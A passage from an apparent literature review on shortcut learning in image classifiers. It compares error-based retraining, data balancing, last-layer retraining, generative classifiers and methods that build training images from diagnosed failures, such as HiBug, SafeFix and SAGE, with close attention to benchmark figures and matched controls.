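*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why a learned shortcut may be hard to reverse. The theory models each training image as a player that can update the network mainly through its core feature or mainly through its shortcut feature. Each of these two strategies trains a different group of neurons. The payoff is how much the loss on that image falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more images, and images occasionally switch strategies at random.

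Let c and s be the amounts of training that the core neurons and the shortcut neurons have received so far, and let γ measure how much a push on one group affects the other. If a fraction α of the images uses the core strategy, the average payoffs are:

- core strategy: (1 + γs − c) × [α − γ(1 − α)]
- shortcut strategy: (1 − s − γc) × [γα + (1 − α)]

The simulations start with s = 0.4 and c = 0.02 because the network learns the shortcut first. If γ is 0.5, the core strategy yields a larger gain only when α is above about 57%. Below that, the shortcut keeps spreading, even though every image would gain more if all of them used the core strategy. The theory's main argument for training on errors is that the fraction α counts each image in proportion to the size of its error, so giving more weight to hard images that use the core strategy raises α directly.

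The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, training on the whole dataset at every step leads to the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches leads to the core strategy. The mix of strategies varies between batches, so the core strategy can spread.

They tested this on digits whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. A network trained on the full dataset at each step reached 97.10% test accuracy, and one trained on batches of 128 reached 98.06%. This is weak evidence because the difference is under one point and the test images had the same colour pattern as the training images. The gradients of individual images are better evidence, since they clustered by colour after full-dataset training and by digit class after small-batch training.

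Random batches cannot be a complete remedy, because almost all image classifiers train on them and many still learn shortcuts. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network can keep lowering its loss by memorising noise, and because a shortcut that has already received a lot of training is difficult to undo. The theory also depends on core and shortcut features having separate neurons. In a small network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, the researchers found three that represented the digit and one that represented its colour. Larger networks may not separate the features as clearly.

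### Selecting hard examples in a linear model

A separate line of theory concerns whether classifiers learn faster from hard examples. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) use this theory in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* to justify generating images that a classifier is uncertain about.

In their model, an image is a list x of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Its label is the sign of w₀ · x, where w₀ is the true direction. A second direction, w_s, selects the training images. An image stays in the training set only if

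|w_s · x| ≤ ξ,

which means that it lies close to the boundary of a classifier that uses w_s. The researchers then fit a new linear classifier to the selected images. They calculate its error in the limit where d and the number of images n both become very large while their ratio stays fixed.

The result depends on the angle between w_s and w₀. If the two directions are the same, the selected images are the true borderline cases. If they are at right angles, an image's closeness to the selecting boundary is unrelated to how hard it is, so the selection is no better than random. Which images are hard also changes as the new classifier learns, so Askari-Hemmat and colleagues recommend updating w_s during training. For d = 512, their theory predicts that selecting hard images gives the same accuracy with fewer training images, but that accuracy falls if the selection is too strict.

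Their error formula is approximate because it treats a non-normal quantity as normally distributed, so it would give an error of about 9% even for a classifier that had found w₀ exactly. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) uses the exact expression, in which the error is the angle between the learned and true directions, divided by π. Both formulas give a lower error for a smaller angle, so they rank selection rules in the same order.

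*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how large the gain can be when w_s equals the true direction w₀ and images are plentiful. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 40 inputs and 4,000 images, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for training on all the images and 0.23% for training on the best 80, which lie in thin bands near the boundary but not right on it. This is a best case because it assumes the true direction is already known, which would make training a classifier unnecessary.

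Easy examples are sometimes a better choice than hard ones. When there are far fewer images than inputs, Dohmatob finds that a perfect selector should keep the easiest 54% and a poor one should keep everything. When the labels come from a flawed source, Dohmatob and colleagues show that easy examples can be better even with plenty of data. They saw a similar change on ImageNet, where one model both labelled and selected the training images. Easy images worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 examples, and hard ones did when it had learned from 1.2 million.

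The model of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues contains no spurious cue. Every direction perpendicular to w₀ is noise unrelated to the label, and the test images come from the same distribution as the original training images. The theory therefore supports the claim that hard examples speed up learning, but not that they remove shortcuts. Its selection rule could even work against removing them. A classifier that relies on the background is confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so the photograph lies far from its decision boundary. The rule would discard that photograph and keep those of birds on marshes and beaches, where the background is ambiguous.

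## Does training on real errors reduce reliance on shortcuts?

On benchmarks with one known cue, training on a classifier's own errors can greatly raise accuracy on conflict images. The two methods that established this approach, from 2020 and 2021, look for errors in the original training set, so they need no new photographs. They also don't require anyone to mark which training images contain the cue. Later researchers found that much of the gain depends on how the methods are tuned, and that simpler remedies often work just as well.

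### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) starts from two observations. The first is that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. A network trained to name the colour was almost always right, even though the correlation in its training images was just as strong. The second observation is that early in training, networks fit the images in which the colour matches the digit. The loss on the other images rises at first and starts to fall only when the loss on the matching images is close to zero.

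Their method trains two networks side by side. One of them, the biased network, learns the cue on purpose. Its loss for each image is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which favours images that the network already gets right. Suppose q is 0.5, p is 0.81 for a matching image and p is 0.04 for a conflict image. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the conflict image pushes on the network's output about five times as hard as the matching one. Under the new loss they push about equally hard, so the far more numerous matching images dominate.

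The main network, which is the one people would use, trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image x has the weight

W(x) = L_biased(x) / (L_biased(x) + L_main(x)),

where each L is that network's cross-entropy loss on the image. If the biased network gives the correct label of a matching image a probability of 99% and the main network gives it 70%, the weight is about 0.03. If the probabilities for a conflict image are 5% and 50%, the weight is about 0.81, or 30 times as much.

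On the coloured digits, the method worked only with a deliberately biased network. With that network, it raised accuracy on the unbiased test from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues used an ordinary network instead, accuracy was 49.9%. An ordinary network partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its loss is less reliable for identifying conflict images.

The method also raised average accuracy on photographs, from 51.9% to 63.0%. Nam and colleagues collected pictures of six activities. The training pictures showed each activity in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test pictures showed it in other places.

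### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified the idea into two separate rounds of training:

1. Train an ordinary network, the identification model, for a limited number of passes through the training set.
2. Collect all the training images that it mislabels. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each image in the error set appears λ times and every other image appears once.
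4. Train the final model on this new set in the ordinary way.

The first round of training has to be short because a network that trains for long enough memorises the conflict images and leaves no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when this round lasted 40 to 60 passes through the training data, and worse when it was shorter or longer.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with four others. CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of images with the highest current loss. Group DRO, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, uses group labels to optimise for the worst-performing group.

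| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

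Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 4.0 and 7.6 points, respectively, as expected when a model stops using a cue that is usually right. Each benchmark labels only one cue, so these scores don't measure whether a network that stops using that cue relies more on another, a shift known as the Whac-A-Mole problem.

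#### What the error set contains

The method relies on the errors being mostly conflict images, which is only partly true on Waterbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, and the error set included 49 of these (87.5%). The published proportions imply that it also included roughly 70 landbirds over water, 4 landbirds over land and 136 waterbirds over water. More than half of the errors were therefore images whose background matched the bird.

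Liu and colleagues suggest that the error set includes images of waterbirds over water because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, which biases the network towards "landbird". Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from correcting class imbalance rather than from weakening the link between bird and background.

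Another test replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86.0%. This suggests that the misclassified photographs helped by showing which groups needed more weight, since other photographs from the same groups, such as waterbirds on land, worked about as well.

Choosing the error set once and keeping it may work better than updating it often. When Liu and colleagues updated the set with the final model's current errors every 10 or 20 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. CVaR DRO changes its selection constantly, and at some points in training it included only 20% of the waterbirds on land.

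### The need for group labels in tuning

Every method listed as label-free in the table still used some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of training, the factor λ and other settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images used to compare versions of a model. Measuring that accuracy requires someone to know the cue and label it in those images.

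Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead made the results much worse. Worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. For Learning from Failure, it fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy favours settings that leave the network relying on the shortcut, including longer training and weaker regularisation (penalties that limit how closely a network can fit its training data).

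Just Train Twice needs only a few labelled validation images. With 119 for Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual number, it still reached 86.9%, and with half of those removed it reached 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were sufficient. Labelling takes little work when the cue is known, but the method does not help anyone who has yet to discover the cue. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore classifies Just Train Twice as supervised by validation group labels, not as unsupervised.

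### Is balancing the data enough?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such methods are needed. They tested two simple changes: sampling training images so that every class or group appears equally often, and discarding images until every class or group is the size of the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and selected the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images.

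| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Just Train Twice scored about the same as before on Waterbirds, but its advantage over ordinary training disappeared. On CelebA, the score for ordinary training rose from 47.2% in the earlier study to 79.7% here, with no change to the data. Careful tuning alone could therefore have produced much of the improvement that researchers had credited to error training. The comparison slightly disadvantages Just Train Twice because it has six settings to tune and ordinary training has four, so 50 combinations cover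 its options less thoroughly. Its CelebA result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

The best Waterbirds result came from discarding images until all four groups were the same size. The smallest group has 56 images, so this network trained on only 224 of the 4,795. This fits the earlier finding that large networks do better when trained on a small, balanced set than when the conflict images are given extra weight. Discarding images also depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping and strong penalties, the method's average score over four benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, compared with 9.9 for Just Train Twice.

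Balancing groups requires a label for the cue on every training image. Balancing classes doesn't require those labels, but it can weaken a shortcut only when the shortcut is tied to a difference in class size. If the classes were already equal in size, it would not stop a classifier from using snow to identify shovels. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with three equally large classes, Idrissi and colleagues found that class balancing scored 68.0% and ordinary training 67.6%. Just Train Twice, an error-training method, did no better, at 67.5%.

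### Is retraining the last layer enough?

If a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the core features, it can be corrected by changing how much weight its last layer gives each feature, and it doesn't have to be trained on its errors from start to finish. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

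An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original test images to 93.7% on the grey ones. The gain was larger for a network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds. It scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones, where a network trained on balanced data scored about the same. This means it had learned to recognise the birds even though its training data had no images with conflicting backgrounds.

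To reduce reliance on shortcuts, Deep Feature Reweighting keeps all the layers of an ordinary network except the last, then fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is the same size. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Both were higher than the published results for Just Train Twice, and so was its average accuracy.

The small balanced set came from the validation images, so this method trains on group labels that Just Train Twice uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that it makes sense to train on those labels because nearly all methods need them anyway.

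Retraining the last layer can only reweight core features that the network has already learned. The Waterbirds network may have learned them from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Each training image joined two pictures, one of them a handwritten digit that served as the cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could predict the other picture's class almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. It did poorly only when the digit always matched the label and the other picture was much more complex, a car or a truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the classifier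 susceptible to spurious cues.

The two approaches can also be combined. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and others (2023) that retrains the last layer on images withheld from the original training, giving more weight to those with a high loss. These are errors on images the network could not have memorised, and the method does not need a balanced set.

### Generative classifiers

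A different remedy uses no errors at all. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns to model the whole image for each class, so it has to represent the bird as well as the water. To classify an image x, it picks the class y with the largest value of

p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(x | y) is the probability of the image given the class and p(y) is how common the class is.

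Li and colleagues proposed generative classifiers as a way to avoid shortcuts, and used a diffusion model as the classifier. They add noise to the image and have the model predict that noise once for each class, repeating this with several noise samples. They then choose the class with the smallest average prediction error.

Every method was trained from scratch, and the settings were chosen without group labels, as a developer who did not know the shortcut cue would have to do.

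| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

Under these conditions, neither error-based method gave a useful gain, and both made results on CelebA worse. Tuning only partly explains the low Waterbirds scores. Just Train Twice still scored 62.5% when Liu and colleagues tuned it by average accuracy, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Reweighting errors seems to work better when the network starts with good features.

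The generative classifier's lead is large on Waterbirds but only half a point over class balancing on CelebA. It also had a different architecture from the other networks. On Waterbirds, it was more accurate on ordinary test images too (96.8%, compared with 88.8% for ordinary training), and its worst-group accuracy was about what the trend for ordinary classifiers predicts at that level of accuracy. It may therefore be a better classifier overall on that dataset without being unusually resistant to the shortcut. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was above the trend. The method is also slow when there are many classes, because it runs the diffusion model several times for each one.

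### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still include the two error-based methods, but as baselines that newer methods beat. In the results collected by *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), the strongest earlier method with group labels has a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, among methods that use no group labels even for tuning, one that adds generated images has the best worst-group accuracy, leading by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 on CelebA.

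*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds with no conflict images in training. On this version, Learning from Failure raised worst-group accuracy by 15.1 points, from 46.4% to 61.5%, slightly more than the 14.2-point gain on the usual version, from 64.9% to 79.1%. Extra weight on conflict images cannot explain the improvement because there were none. The method may have given more weight to images with an unclear background, where the bird was more informative.

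High scores on these benchmarks may also fail to carry over when the test data changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' smallest groups between training and testing, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. A classifier can apparently learn to recognize the few kinds of waterbird it has seen on land while still relying on the background.

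### A test with a matched control

An experiment in Zhang, Ren and colleagues' *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tests whether a classifier still uses a cue by adding the cue to test images and counting the predictions that change. This is a more direct test than worst-group accuracy. The experiment also has a matched control, which most studies of error training lack.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of every automobile image. After this second stage, adding the patch to 9,000 test images of other classes changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it. The network correctly classified only 48.3% of automobiles without the patch.

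To correct the network, they fine-tuned it on 50 chosen images along with a larger sample of replayed training images. About half of the 50 were counterexamples, such as an image of a ship with the patch, labeled "ship". The rest were images of automobiles without the patch. The matched control used the same 50 images and labels, but without the patch on the images of other classes. Another control used 50 random images.

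| Chosen images | Fall in patch sensitivity: counterexamples | Fall: same images without the patch | Fall: random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 images, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101 after training on counterexamples, and to about 0.248 in the matched control. Further training alone therefore accounts for more than a third of the improvement. The remaining 0.146 comes from the patch appearing with the wrong class. The advantage over the control grew with the number of counterexamples, while the controls stayed flat. Counterexamples reduced sensitivity more than the control did in all five networks tested.

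Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. This gain is harder to attribute to the counterexamples, because the matched control contained the same clean automobiles and Zhang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on that class. The same fine-tuning lowered overall accuracy by at most one percentage point in any network that had never learned the shortcut.

This is the clearest evidence that conflict images weaken a shortcut because of the conflict and not because they are extra data. But the researchers created the cue and could add it to any image, so they did not have to find natural errors or work out what had caused them.

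### Searching the web for failures

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used real photographs to look for failures that were not known in advance. Their tool, AdaVision, helps a person search LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion captioned web images. The person types a topic, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and CLIP finds matching photographs. The classifier labels them, and the person marks some of the results as correct, wrong or off topic. The next search combines the topic with the photographs that the classifier got wrong, so it returns more images like them. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further topics based on those that have produced many errors.

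In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a plain CLIP search. Some failures were clearly shortcuts, such as the vision transformer ViT-H/14 associating kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons. Others involved difficult images or unfamiliar objects.

The topics also described real weaknesses. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of new photographs matching them, compared with 1.3% of generic photographs of the same classes. A ResNet-50, which was not used in the search, failed on 56.9% of the new photographs and 15.7% of the generic ones.

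#### Fine-tuning on the failures

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics covering six classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 generic photographs of those classes from the same web collection.

| Test images | Before | After 600 generic images | After 600 AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
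| New photographs on the same topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New photographs on the same topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

On new photographs from LAION-5B, accuracy rose by 18.6 points. Training on the generic images alone raised it by 9.9 points, so choosing images through the classifier's failures added 8.7. The added gain was similar on Google's photographs, at 7.7 points, which suggests that the classifier had not merely adapted to the style of one collection.

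The researchers used contrasting topics to check whether the fix created the opposite mistake. Training a classifier on bananas in kitchens might make it stop recognising microwaves there, so they tested it on microwaves in kitchens. They also tested it on witches with cauldrons after training it on witches with brooms. Accuracy on 19 such topics did not fall.

The last row best tests whether the benefit extends beyond the failures people had found. It covers five image collections that differ from ImageNet, for example by including sketches or unusual viewpoints. Here the gain from AdaVision images was only 1.9 points larger than the gain from generic ones. Most of the benefit of training on the failures was limited to failures of the same kind.

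The experiment isolates shortcuts less cleanly than the CIFAR-10 patch does. Gao and colleagues did not remove countertops from the photographs to see whether the classifier still depended on them, and some of the 30 topics may have been hard for reasons other than shortcuts. The experiment also covered only six classes and one round of fine-tuning.

### Training on photographs like those in ImageNet-A

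ImageNet-A is one of the five collections in that last row, but the average does not show how much accuracy on it changed. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on most of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where accuracy remained below 2%. Gao and colleagues did better, possibly because they had 100 photographs per class instead of about 30, a much stronger classifier, and errors grouped into topics, so that each test photograph had similar ones in the training set. ImageNet-A limits how often the same confusion can recur, which makes such similar photographs less likely.

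Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, tried to correct a classifier using a single misclassified image. They wanted the correction to fix similar errors too, without changing unrelated predictions. In one experiment, they collected 100 photographs of volleyballs that a vision transformer had labelled "basketball", and fine-tuned different parts of the network on one photograph at a time. Fine-tuning the feed-forward layers in blocks 8 to 10 of 12 gave the best balance between the two aims. Fine-tuning the attention layers, which compare patches of the image, changed too many unrelated predictions.

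The full method trains a second network to choose which parameters to change for each error, and it gave a better balance than the other editing methods tested. So one natural error can help correct others of the same kind. It is less certain that this removes a shortcut, since a classifier may confuse a volleyball with a basketball because of the ball's shape rather than the court around it.

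## How does a diagnosed shortcut guide the making of new training images?

Once researchers know which shortcut a classifier uses, they can generate images that contradict it. If a classifier recognises shovels by snow, the new images should show shovels on lawns and snowy scenes without shovels, so snow no longer predicts the label. This takes four steps: find the attribute on which the classifier fails, make images that break its link with the class, check that the images show what was intended, and retrain the classifier. Early methods turned the diagnosis directly into a text prompt and skipped the check.

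### From errors to prompts

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, describe a way to turn a classifier's errors into a caption. They run the classifier on photographs it did not train on and convert each one into CLIP features. For each class, they then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between the photographs the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For an image with features x, the SVM calculates

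h(x) = w · x + b,

and a negative value means that it expects an error. The vector w is the failure direction. Images far along it one way are the easiest for the classifier, and images far along it the other way are the hardest.

CLIP maps captions into the same feature space as images, so the SVM can score them too. The researchers combine lists of colours and settings into many candidate captions, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". They subtract the features of the plain caption "a photo of a cat" from those of each candidate to isolate the effect of the added words. They use the lowest-scoring caption to describe the errors.

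The first test of the SVMs used a known shortcut. A network was trained to tell old faces from young ones on a part of CelebA where most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as errors. Doubling the weight of the flagged training images raised accuracy on young men from 56.8% to 59.0% and on old women from 54.2% to 56.8%. Doubling the weight of every image in those two groups raised accuracy only slightly more, to 60.0% for young men and 56.9% for old women.

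The method identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard for a network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10. Jain and colleagues gave the captions for the hard images to Stable Diffusion, generated 100 images per class and retrained the network's last layer on the generated and original images. As a control, they generated the same number of images from the plain captions. The targeted images gave higher accuracy on the real test photographs that best fitted the hard captions. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%, and to 78.4% with the control images.

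The captions do not show whether a slice is hard because of a shortcut or because it is rare. The method also finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a shortcut that causes fewer errors.

In *HiBug*, Chen, Li and Xu start from named attributes instead. They use ChatGPT to propose attributes for the task, such as hair colour or background, and the vision-language model BLIP to assign each photograph a value for every attribute. They then measure accuracy on each slice, meaning the photographs that share a combination of values. They distinguish slices that are rare in training from cases where the classifier's predictions follow an attribute, such as predicting "no lipstick" for men. To make new images, they put the attribute values of the 200 worst slices for each class into prompts, such as one describing a black dog with a person in front of a snowy background.

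The experiment covered ten ImageNet classes. Its matched control used prompts that contained only the class name. The original network had a 12.7% error rate on a separate test set.

| Generated images added | Error rate, class name only | Error rate, HiBug prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having more images of the right classes. With 10,000 images, using class names alone reduced the error rate by 3.9 points, and adding the diagnosis reduced it by another 0.8 points, or about 16 of roughly 2,000 test photographs. Real photographs were more useful, and adding 1,000 from the weak slices lowered the error rate to 9.8%.

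The original network mislabelled 37.2% of the first 1,000 images made with HiBug prompts, compared with 16.5% of those made from class names. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the prompts produce difficult cases, but the method does not check the images, so some may not have shown the intended object. The researchers limited the experiment to ImageNet classes because Stable Diffusion could not reliably draw the right class for their other two tasks, recognising lipstick and identifying retail products.

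### How SafeFix makes and checks its images

In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out two problems with relying on prompts alone. The generated images differ from the training photographs in more ways than intended, and the diffusion model often does not follow part of the prompt. In one example, the prompt describes a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair, but the model generates a darker-skinned man with black hair.

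They measured this on the lipstick task by training a network on 80% of the generated images and testing it on the rest. With 1,000 images, accuracy was 63.4% for images made by HiBug's method and 82.6% for those made by their own method. The lower accuracy suggests that many of HiBug's images did not match their labels, although they may also have been harder to learn because they were more varied.

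SafeFix, their alternative, works as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** As in HiBug, large models propose attributes and assign their values. SafeFix selects values that are both rare and inaccurate, which means that they occur in less than 5% of the images and that the classifier's accuracy on them is at least one point below average.
2. **Generation.** The program extracts a soft outline from a real training photograph. ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion, makes the new picture follow this outline, while a prompt supplies the new attributes. A smiling, black-haired person without lipstick might become a sad, red-haired person without lipstick. The label stays the same.
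3. **Filtering.** A vision-language model, usually Qwen2.5-VL, answers yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether the person has brown skin and whether the person is wearing lipstick. SafeFix keeps a picture only if every answer matches the intended attributes and the original label.
4. **Retraining.** The classifier trains on the original photographs and the accepted pictures together.

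An outline preserves a face's shape and pose but little of its colour, and lipstick is mostly colour. The question about the label is therefore important, even though Xu and colleagues report that more than 98% of the pictures kept the right label. The filter accepted 70–80% of pictures overall. In one failure, the diffusion model turned the background red instead of the hair. In another, it made a leather barber chair pink but kept the leather texture, although the prompt specified fabric.

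Xu and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, with lipstick as the label, and on ImageNet10, a set of ten object classes, such as backpack and purse, that differs from the ten HiBug used. For the two networks other than CLIP, the target attributes were red hair, brown skin and sadness on CelebA, and pink colour and fabric texture on ImageNet10. The table shows accuracy after adding 1,000 images on CelebA or 100 on ImageNet10.

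| Task and network | Original | HiBug prompts | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 90.68% | 90.93% | 91.69% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 85.07% | 87.60% | 87.65% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 89.85% | 90.03% | 90.72% |
| ImageNet10, ResNet-18 | 71.81% | 73.27% | 74.08% |
| ImageNet10, ViT-B/16 | 97.46% | 97.45% | 98.01% |
| ImageNet10, CLIP | 93.73% | 93.35% | 94.25% |

SafeFix had the highest accuracy in every row, but its lead over HiBug was small for the vision transformer on CelebA. On the same task with ResNet-18, adding the filter to HiBug's prompts raised accuracy by 0.22 points, following real outlines without the filter raised it by 0.42, and doing both raised it by 0.76. Generating more images did not clearly improve accuracy. On ImageNet10, ResNet-18 reached 73.12% with 500 generated images and 73.65% with 1,000, both lower than with 100.

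### Did SafeFix repair the slices it targeted?

On ImageNet10, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric ones. Accuracy on photographs with a rocky background, which the researchers had not targeted, did not change. They conclude that the benefit is mostly limited to the weaknesses they diagnosed.

The slices are too small to support this conclusion firmly. Xu and colleagues do not give their sizes, but the 5% limit means that each has fewer than 130 of the 2,600 validation photographs. The percentages for pink then fit a slice of 103 photographs, of which the network got 72 right before the repair and 77 after it. The percentages for fabric fit 41 photographs with a gain of four, 82 with a gain of eight, or 123 with a gain of twelve. Retraining the same network from a different random start could plausibly change that many predictions,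 and the researchers do not report repeated runs.

These counts also suggest that most of the overall improvement came from outside the two slices. Accuracy rose from 71.81% to 74.08%, or 59 more correct photographs, and the two slices account for at most 17 of them.

Red hair follows the same pattern. With 10,000 generated images, ResNet-18 correctly classified about 200 more of CelebA's 20,000 validation photographs, but only eight or nine of these showed red hair. The paper reports that 559 of the 621 red-hair photographs were classified correctly before the repair and 567 after it, although its final percentage fits 568. It is unclear whether red hair met the criteria for repair, which required accuracy to be at least one point below average. The paper gives the original accuracy as 89.01% in one place and 90.02% in another, and the second figure is only 0.66 points below average.

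#### A test of the diagnosis

To test whether the diagnosis matters, Xu and colleagues used CLIP, which had low accuracy on yellow hair but not on red hair, though both colours were rare. Training on generated images with yellow hair raised accuracy on real photographs of yellow hair by 5.14 points. When the generated images had red hair instead, accuracy on real photographs of red hair fell by 0.81 points, or about five photographs if this is the same slice of 621.

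This is the most direct evidence that SafeFix's diagnosis is useful, because it compares rare attributes the classifier does badly on with rare attributes it doesn't. But the red-hair images improved overall accuracy by a comparable amount, so the diagnosis mattered more for accuracy on the slice than for overall accuracy.

Part of the difference between the slices may also come from how the researchers chose them. They used the same validation photographs to find the weak slices and to measure the repair. When many slices are small, some will have low accuracy partly by chance, and these will tend to improve after any retraining. Yellow hair qualified as a weak slice because its accuracy on these photographs was low, but red hair did not qualify. A separate test set, such as the one HiBug used, would remove this advantage.

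SafeFix also looks for rare attributes, which are not necessarily shortcuts. Lipstick in CelebA is strongly linked to gender, and the edits are meant to leave gender unchanged. The new images therefore largely preserve that link, so a classifier that uses gender to predict lipstick can keep doing so.

According to Xu and colleagues, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses image search engines to retrieve real photographs for the weak slices instead of generating images.

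*SAGE* needs no named attributes. It groups each class's training images by their features in a pretrained network, assuming that images with the same cue will end up together. Brief fine-tuning then teaches Stable Diffusion to associate an invented word with each group. The researchers generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring small groups, and make a separate balanced set for retraining the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA with hair colour as the label. Both benchmarks have a known cue, so they test reliance on a shortcut more directly than SafeFix's slices do. The researchers acknowledge that a small group may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious cue.

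### Correcting the classifier's own counterfactuals

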